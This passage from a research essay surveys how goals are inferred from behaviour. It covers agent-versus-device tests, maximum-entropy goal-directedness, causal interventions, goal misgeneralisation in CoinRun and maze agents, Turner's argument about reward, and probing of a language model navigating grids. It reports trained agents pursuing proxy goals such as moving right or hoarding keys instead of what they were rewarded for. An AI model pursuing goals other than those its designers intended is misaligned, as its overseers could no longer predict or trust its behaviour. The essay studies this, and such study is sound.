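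The information term changes behaviour as well as notation. Suppose the robot can go left and see a human for certain, or go right, where there is a paperclip with probability q and otherwise nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities is indifferent at q = 0.5. The active-inference robot also values finding out what is on the right, so it is indifferent at about q = 0.23. An observer who measured its utilities with von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would put a human 23% of the way from nothing to a paperclip, although the robot's g for a human is halfway between the two. The robot would even choose an 88% chance of a paperclip over a certain one, which no expected-utility maximiser that prefers a paperclip to nothing would do.

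## Tests of whether a system is maximising anything

Anyone who infers a reward function from behaviour assumes that one exists. But inverse reinforcement learning would produce a reward function even for a falling stone, a thermostat or a robot that always turns left. Several researchers have therefore looked for tests of whether a system is maximising anything.

### Why every policy passes an unrestricted test

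Any deterministic system maximises the utility function U that assigns 1 to the action the system would take in each situation and 0 to every other action. If the system randomises, U can assign 1 to every action it might take. The system still maximises U, but so would one that always took the same one of those actions.

This works because the utility can depend on the action itself. It can instead depend on the consequences, if we describe them in enough detail. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* points out that every object in the universe maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Similarly, adding the judges' own votes to the outcome made them maximisers.

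Rohin Shah used the result against *coherence arguments*, according to which you do best, whatever you care about, by giving it consistent numerical values and maximising their expected sum. Some people had concluded from these arguments that advanced AI systems would pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, illustrates his objection with a creature that just twitches. Twitching maximises some utility function, so maximising one can't be enough for having a goal.

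To write down U, we have to know what the system does after every history, so we cannot use U to predict anything we didn't already know. The paperclip-first robot's utilities are more useful, because we can use three numbers to predict its choices in all nine corridors. To detect this difference, a test has to restrict which utility functions it accepts, for example to those that depend only on the object the robot gets.

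MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two such restrictions. The observer can require that the utility not depend on the system's own actions, or can penalise complicated utility functions. Another approach is to change the environment and check whether the system's behaviour changes as the utility function implies.

### Goal-seekers against input-output rules

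The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a physical stance, in which we predict a system from its mechanism, from an *intentional stance*, in which we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between these stances into a comparison of probabilities. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal in a known environment. If the observer initially considers both equally likely, then

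P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all goal-seekers under consideration, and M_d is the same average over all input-output rules. A goal or rule that fits the behaviour contributes a lot to its average, but a large collection of possible rules spreads its probability over many behaviours the observer did not see.

Suppose a robot visits each of two forked corridors five times. One has a paperclip on the left and a human on the right, and the other has them reversed. If the robot is a device, it has a separate, unknown probability of going left in each corridor. With all values equally likely beforehand, the probability that it goes in a given direction all five times is 1/6 per corridor, or 1/36 for both. If the robot is an agent, it wants either paperclips or humans and has a single unknown error rate between 0 and 1.

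| Behaviour | M_d | M_g | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| always takes the paperclip | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| always goes left | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 1.3% |

A goal explains the paperclip robot better because one preference covers both corridors, whereas the device needs two unrelated habits. If the robot instead made ten identical choices in only one corridor, M_d and M_g would both be 1/11, and the observer would learn nothing about which explanation is better. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the general objection that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot describe them more briefly than a list would.

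The comparison also doesn't show what the robot in the first row wants. An agent that wants humans and has an error rate of 1 fits just as well as one that wants paperclips and never errs, like the planner that minimises −v.

Orseau and colleagues tested a larger version in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on what was in front of it, which gave 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. In the table, the lower entry marks the better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

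| Path | −ln M_d (device) | −ln M_g (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The formula gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, but only because it allows no third possibility. In another trial, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When agents had to keep the same goal, a device explained this path better than an agent did (64.49 against 92.14, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, an agent explained it better (30.30).

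This method puts preferences in the optimiser, since all the possible agents face the same grid but want different balloons. The observer needs to see only one path, but must know the layout and choose which goals and rules to consider. Adding every computable rule to the devices would weaken the comparison, because some of these rules are programs that plan towards a goal. The description of an agent as a device would then be at most as long as such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting a program's running time, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

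### How well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a candidate utility function U, they construct a family of predicted policies, one for each level of success that a system could achieve. Each policy achieves its level while being otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

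π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]), summed over all actions d′

The number β measures how strongly the system favours actions with higher expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and it approaches perfect maximisation as β grows. With k possible actions, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = the highest value, over all β, of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k)]

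For several decisions, we add up the terms inside the brackets.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best prediction also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = log 2. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

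If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a stated set. The observer can define this set by choosing *target variables* and allowing every utility function that depends only on them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets cheese, the observer needs to consider only three utility functions, which represent preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. The result can depend on which target variables the observer chooses.

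| Mouse's policy | Target: gets cheese | Target: direction of movement | Target: cheese's position and direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| left or right at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the targets in the last column, every policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score, so the result is trivial again. With cheese as the target, a mouse that always goes left scores zero. The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

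Their experiments used a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff and wind. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured optimal policies. The score for the true reward fell, since more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score for an unknown utility function stayed high. The optimal policy went to the nearest squares in the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its actions better than the true reward did. An observer who took the best-scoring function as the system's goal would therefore have been wrong.

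MEG also cannot distinguish ends from means. If a decision affects a target only through intermediate variables, MEG is at least as high for those variables as for the target. For a mouse that moves to a square to get cheese, MEG is therefore at least as high for the mouse's position as for getting the cheese.

The preferences are again in the optimiser, as a candidate U that the observer combines with a known environment. The observer needs the policy, or enough records of its behaviour to estimate the score, and must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The result applies only to situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can score very differently if that move takes them to different places. A low score can also mean that the observer did not think of the right target or, as Arghal and colleagues point out for behavioural tests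 in general, that the system is unable to achieve its goal.

### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and 25% of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the mouse cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. A mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. It would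 also switch if the cheese were still on the right 90% of the time but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

Further interventions separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Suppose instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. If it then stops adapting to where the cheese is, it had been adapting because of what its choice led to. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* applies such interventions to every pair of variables and labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

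Here the preferences are in the task, since utility is one of the variables in the causal model. The experimenter changes how that variable depends on the others, and the observer doesn't need to know in advance which variable it is. The experimenter must be able to change each relationship while keeping the others fixed. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right decisions and utilities only if the system also responds optimally every time and never switches between equally good policies without a reason.

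Many systems, once built, cannot adapt when their actions start to have different effects. A thermostat designed for a heater but connected to an air conditioner keeps cooling a cold room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is therefore not the thermostat alone but the thermostat together with the process that created it.

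The same applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. If the cheese was usually on the right during training, the policy will keep going right after the cheese moves. To see it adapt, the experimenter has to retrain it with the cheese on the left. An observer who has only the finished policy cannot perform this test, however many trials they run.

Including the process may also change what we conclude the system is maximising. The simulated animals that avoided thirst learned from a reward function that penalised it. A search had selected that reward function because it led to high fitness. If the experimenters had changed the definition of fitness, the search would have selected a different reward function, so the search and the animals together adapt to fitness.

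### Goals and beliefs from the policy alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the observer knows only the system's policy, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. The observer looks for an imaginary environment in which this policy would be optimal. The test does not use the real environment, which the observer in the previous three tests knows or can intervene in.

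The imaginary environment, called a *teleo-environment*, responds to each action with an input and also produces a signal for success or failure that the system cannot see. The policy is optimal if no other has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The environment's behaviour represents the system's beliefs, and the success signal represents its goal. If a robot goes left, the observer may say that it wants a paperclip and expects one on the left, or that it wants a human and expects one there. The task includes both preferences and beliefs, but it exists only in the observer's interpretation.

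Every policy has at least one such interpretation, because all policies are equally good in an environment where success is impossible. McGregor and colleagues therefore consider a stricter condition, that the policy is the *only* optimal one. They prove that a policy meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it permanently rules out success. A randomising policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these must succeed at least as often as the mixture does, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. The always-left robot passes this test and a robot that tosses a coin fails it, but these results have little to do with whether either robot has a goal.

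McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. It rules out a test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. But Orseau and colleagues compare how probable the behaviour is under two limited sets of explanations, so the mere existence of an elaborate goal that fits isn't evidence that the system is an agent. The theorem does show that such a test can tell agents from other systems only because of the limits and weights that the observer chose.

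The framework also shows why reading beliefs directly from actions can be misleading. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and cannot tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, and if it failed, action B would bring a first. To maximise the probability of at least one success, the system should choose B, which makes that outcome certain, whereas A leaves its probability at 0.9. An observer who assumed that the system wanted to succeed on its next step would conclude that it believed its first step had probably failed, when it should believe that step had probably succeeded.

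McGregor and colleagues therefore describe the system as updating its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that this always gives a permissible interpretation of the system's later behaviour, and that ordinary updating on actions and inputs also works for at least one environment. Neither result gives a reason to prefer one interpretation over the others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet provide one, and suspect that limits on the system's memory and reasoning could help. With limited memory, for instance, the only optimal policy may be one that randomises.

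### Does agency depend on the observer?

All four methods require the observer to choose something: the rival explanations, the targets, the causal variables or the imaginary environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that no measurement of agency can avoid this. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it, and argue that each part depends on a *reference frame*:

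- **Boundary.** We can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- **Goal.** Some principle has to exclude trivial goals, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill.
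- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy adapts in the sense that its outputs change with its inputs, but not in the sense that it always responds to the same input in the same way.

*Discovering Agents* gives an example in which the choice of variables changes how many agents a model contains. One common learning program has a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed causal model of this program, the paper's algorithm finds two agents: the actor, which aims for a high rating from the critic, and the critic, which aims to predict accurately. A model with fewer variables contains a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

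Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and give neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice is not arbitrary merely because the observer has to make it. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the track or to another train, but once we have chosen, we can still measure it wrongly. Physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, but nobody has such rules for agency, so we cannot yet say how verdicts in different frames should relate. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's criterion, how useful a description is for prediction, might help to select a frame.

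Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and direct much of their criticism at MEG. In one of their cases, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random gets it as much cheese as any other behaviour would. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that in such cases random behaviour cannot be distinguished from optimal behaviour.

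If U depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese or ends up in the black hole, MEG is zero in both cases, because the mouse cannot affect either outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept a score of zero for the missing cheese, but object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no such goal. They are right, and their point agrees with MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides, since a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

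The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger, now or later. Each of these goals would produce the same movements in the original grid. An experimenter can separate any two of them, for example by offering a yellow object that isn't cheese, but can always think of a finer distinction that nobody has tested. Experiments can therefore rule out goals on a list without showing that the remaining one is exactly right.

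MEG models a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, which might include moving away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theorists can model this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is maximising anything either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but concede that their choice of classifier may have contributed to the result. The experiment is weaker evidence against behavioural tests, because someone could presumably identify the task by checking how well each network performs on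 both.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions can also produce predictions that can be tested. Suppose an observer assumes in advance that the mouse's utility depends only on getting cheese, and estimates β = log 2 because the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer then puts the mouse on ice that makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time, and gives it time to learn this. Moving towards the cheese now has an expected utility of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and moving away has −0.5. This gap is half the original one, so if β stays the same, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and the mouse should move towards the cheese 67% of the time. A mouse with a fixed habit of following the smell of cheese 80% of the time would still do so 80% of the time. Two hundred trials would usually be enough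 to tell these mice apart, and a mouse that moved towards the cheese only half the time would fit neither description.

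## What trained networks and language-model agents pursue

A policy frozen after training may maximise something different from what the training maximised.

A *training algorithm* takes a set of environments and a reward function and returns a policy. It is an optimiser whose options are the possible settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to its input. The payoff of each setting is its expected return, so the preferences are part of the task. An experimenter can change the reward, train again and see how the policy differs.

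A *trained policy* takes an observation, such as an image, and returns an action. Reward is usually not one of its inputs, and after training there may be no reward at all. The essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off only acts after its release, whereas people learn and act at the same time. If a finished policy pursues anything, its preferences must be in its weights, and therefore in the optimiser. Rewriting the reward function no longer affects the policy, so the experimenter has to change the environment.

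### How training for paperclips can produce a robot that goes left

Suppose a robot trains only in forked corridors with a paperclip in the left branch and nothing in the right, and gets a reward of 1 for the paperclip. For each branch, it receives a position signal of 1 if the branch is the left one and a paperclip signal of 0.5 if the branch contains a paperclip. It scores each branch as a × (position signal) + b × (paperclip signal), and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the left branch's score minus the right branch's.

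In these corridors z = a + 0.5b. Each training step raises a and b in proportion to their signals, so if both start at zero, b is always half of a. The paperclip therefore adds only 0.25a to z. When a reaches 4, z is 5 and the robot goes left 99.3% of the time. If we move the paperclip to the right, z falls to 4 − 1 = 3, and the robot still goes left 95% of the time.

The designer rewarded only paperclips, but because the paperclip was always on the left in training, a reward for going left would have produced the same weights. The feature that the network detects more easily dominates. If some training corridors had the paperclip on the right, training there would raise b, the weight on the paperclip, and lower a, the weight on going left.

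### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect in a much larger network. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps and chose each action from the current image alone.

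At least three goals fit the training levels equally well.

| If the policy pursues | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| the coin | goes to the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| the end wall | goes to the end | goes to the end | stays at the wall |
| moving right | goes to the end | goes to the end | continues through the wall |

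When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to get to the wall.

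An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. They suggest the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also show a level where it jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The percentages alone would also fit a weak attraction to coins, like the toy robot's remaining preference for paperclips.

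Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test. Other tasks need more variation. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

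The experiment shows that a correct reward function does not guarantee a policy that pursues what the function rewards. It does not show whether the CoinRun agent has a goal at all. As with the always-left robot, "moving right" could be a goal or merely a habit, though the CoinRun agent is also skilled at dodging.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which could in principle distinguish between these explanations. But they calculated the probabilities only for paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for one that led reliably to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one with mostly random moves. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

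### Signs of a goal inside and outside the policy

The CoinRun agent was trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which trains both a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When the agent could pass through a wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before it did so. If the policy had pursued the highest prediction, the agent would have stopped there. The policy and the critic implied different goals even though they learned from the same rewards, so the agent's goal could not be read from the critic.

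In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing them when extra keys no longer helped.

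A low score in a new environment could also come from incompetence. To check this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores policies by a proxy goal that was never used in training, on 256 levels where the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. The policies that scored badly on the true goal scored well on the proxy, which suggests that incompetence was not the main explanation. However, they could still have been pursuing a third goal that happens to agree with the proxy on those levels.

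### Preferences left over from earlier training

Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice is consistent with the training reward, because the target in training was always both yellow and a diagonal line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal object. The other 96 learned to reach one object and then trained on a second, for three million steps each time. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, recording which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. The objects included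 one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

They tested whether each agent's choices fit a single score for each object, with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[score(A) − score(B)]))

This is noisy maximisation, so the scores serve as utilities for a known kind of optimiser. An agent with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three objects should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 73% of the time. It should choose the first over the third 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.7% of these pairs, although nothing in the training had rewarded consistent choices between two objects.

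Their accuracy measure checks only the direction of each preference. If the agent in the example chose the first object over the third only 60% of the time, the prediction would still count as correct, although the model would be wrong about the strength of the preference. The scores also do not show why an object attracts the agent. For example, it may notice some shapes more easily and head for whatever it notices.

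The scores depended on the whole training history. Agents kept some attraction to features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to it and taught the agent less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The last reward function alone is therefore not enough to work out what such an agent prefers.

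Shape generally mattered more than colour in these experiments, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the gem and the line. The results don't contradict each other, because the objects and mazes differed, but they show how hard it is to predict which feature a network will learn to pursue. Brown and Young therefore propose a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. It represents the agent with a few hidden variables, such as how strongly particular features attract it, and simulates how training would change them. They report good predictions, including for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model.

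### Does a trained policy want reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that policies trained by reinforcement learning usually do not try to maximise reward, although designers often describe the agents that way. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. The robot faced this choice with the delusion box.

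The argument starts from the premise that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot puts rubbish in a bin early in training and its trainer presses a reward button, those computations concern rubbish and bins, not the button, so the reward does not strengthen a desire to have the button pressed. By the time the robot understands the button, it may already care about tidying. It could then foresee that if it pressed the button, this would reinforce button-pressing and make it tidy less, which would be a reason to leave the button alone.

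Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training environment, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most humans do not pursue that above all else.

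Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find a policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that these theorems rely on conditions, such as thorough exploration, that real agents do not meet. For example, a person who never tries cocaine does not learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner also denies that a reward function expresses how good outcomes are, and treats its numbers as instructions for updating a network. Reward shaping supports this view, because very different rewards can lead to the same optimal policy.

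*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Distinguishing the algorithm from the policy resolves part of this disagreement. The algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent did search for weights that earned more reward, but the policy it found walked past the coin. The rest of the disagreement is about how the policy chooses actions. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. Turner accepts that an agent like AIXI, which calculates the expected reward of each plan, is a reward optimiser by design.

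I think Turner is right that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that a policy pursues reward. Whether training produces such a policy is an empirical question, and the toy calculation shows why the answer could go either way. A third signal in the robot, for "this will earn reward", would accompany the other two in training, so its weight would grow too. Turner assumed that early policies have no such signal, but conceded in a later note that language models may have one, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

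The CoinRun experiment does not settle this dispute. Its agent gave up reward by ignoring the coin, but an agent that wanted reward and believed it came from reaching the right end of the level would do the same. Langosco and colleagues never gave the agent a choice between the coin and the reward signal. Because the policy had no memory and received no reward as input, it could not have discovered during a level that the source of reward had moved.

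### Language models that receive a goal in words

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further with methods that include reinforcement learning. When it runs as an agent, a user or developer states a goal in the *prompt*, the text it receives as input, and its output is a series of actions. The stated goal is part of the task, but the policy determines whether the model acts on it. Amin and colleagues' division of a driver's reward into R, for the current task, and a lasting θ fits this case well, since the prompt supplies R and training may have given the model its own θ.

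A language-model agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability or the inclination to do it well. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it measures the relevant capabilities in controlled settings, works out the best behaviour possible with them, and compares the model's actual behaviour on the whole task with that standard.

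For example, suppose a model reads a measurement correctly 90% of the time when that is its only task, and a larger task needs two independent measurements. A model that fully used this ability would get both right 81% of the time. If it gets both right only 50% of the time, this method would count the 31-point gap as a lack of goal-directedness, while a test of performance alone would show only the 50% success rate.

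Everitt and colleagues applied the method to four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. This finding depends on their having measured every ability the tasks require, including the ability to combine steps. A model that can do each step separately may lose track when it has to do them together, and if that weakness was not measured, it would look like unwillingness. The method also takes the stated goal as given, so a low score would not show what the model was pursuing instead, if anything.

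### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for goals in the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it the whole of a grid of walls and open squares as text and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. In preliminary tests with parts of the grid hidden, the model moved into walls and headed for known dead ends, and even a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, backtracked needlessly. Such mistakes would have been hard to distinguish from a failure to pursue the goal.

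The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from fully open to maze-like. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the model attempted each of ten grids ten times. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with those on a shortest path. On average, 97.3% of moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with 100% of moves optimal in open grids and 66.6% in the most maze-like.

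They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence against a simple habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right, because rotating a grid changes the direction of the goal but not the difficulty of reaching it.

Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts. Only a few of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. In a third type of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4%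 against 75.5%), but with about a hundred attempts of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the key belongs in θ. But the model may instead have collected the key because it believed it might need one, since the prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors. An experimenter could separate these explanations by stating in the prompt that this key opens nothing. If the belief explanation is right, the model should then ignore the key.

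### What the activations contained

To find out what the model represented internally, Arghal and colleagues recorded its *activations*, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They trained a much smaller network, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, while a simpler linear probe managed 39%. The decoded maps usually marked the true position of the goal, but often marked neighbouring squares too. Even in the largest grids, the most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

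Arghal and colleagues next tested whether the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% were, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion is plausible, but 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move that is wrong on the real grid would be right on an inaccurate map. In a fairly open grid this could happen often, since two of the four directions may lead towards a given square. Some errors in the maps may also come from the probe rather than the model. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Part of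 that increase is automatic, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned in text about its move, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right more often with the earlier activations, 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline because an agent in a grid often continues in the same direction. The accuracy of the map of the grid also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice of a move.

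A probe can find information that a model does not use. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. It had no effect when they changed a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map. The model's behaviour broadly agrees with the decoded maps, but the experiments do not establish that those maps cause the moves.

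The probes also decoded what Alice's program would store as beliefs and plans, not as wishes. A map that marks the goal square does not show that the model prefers to be there, since the prompt contained the same information. The task was always to reach that square, so a model with a lasting preference for goal squares would have made the same moves as one that follows any instruction. Asking the model to avoid the square would distinguish the two.

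### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Language models can also answer questions about what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They report that larger models made more coherent choices. The approach resembles Brown and Young's, except that the options are written descriptions and nobody brings about the outcome the model picks.

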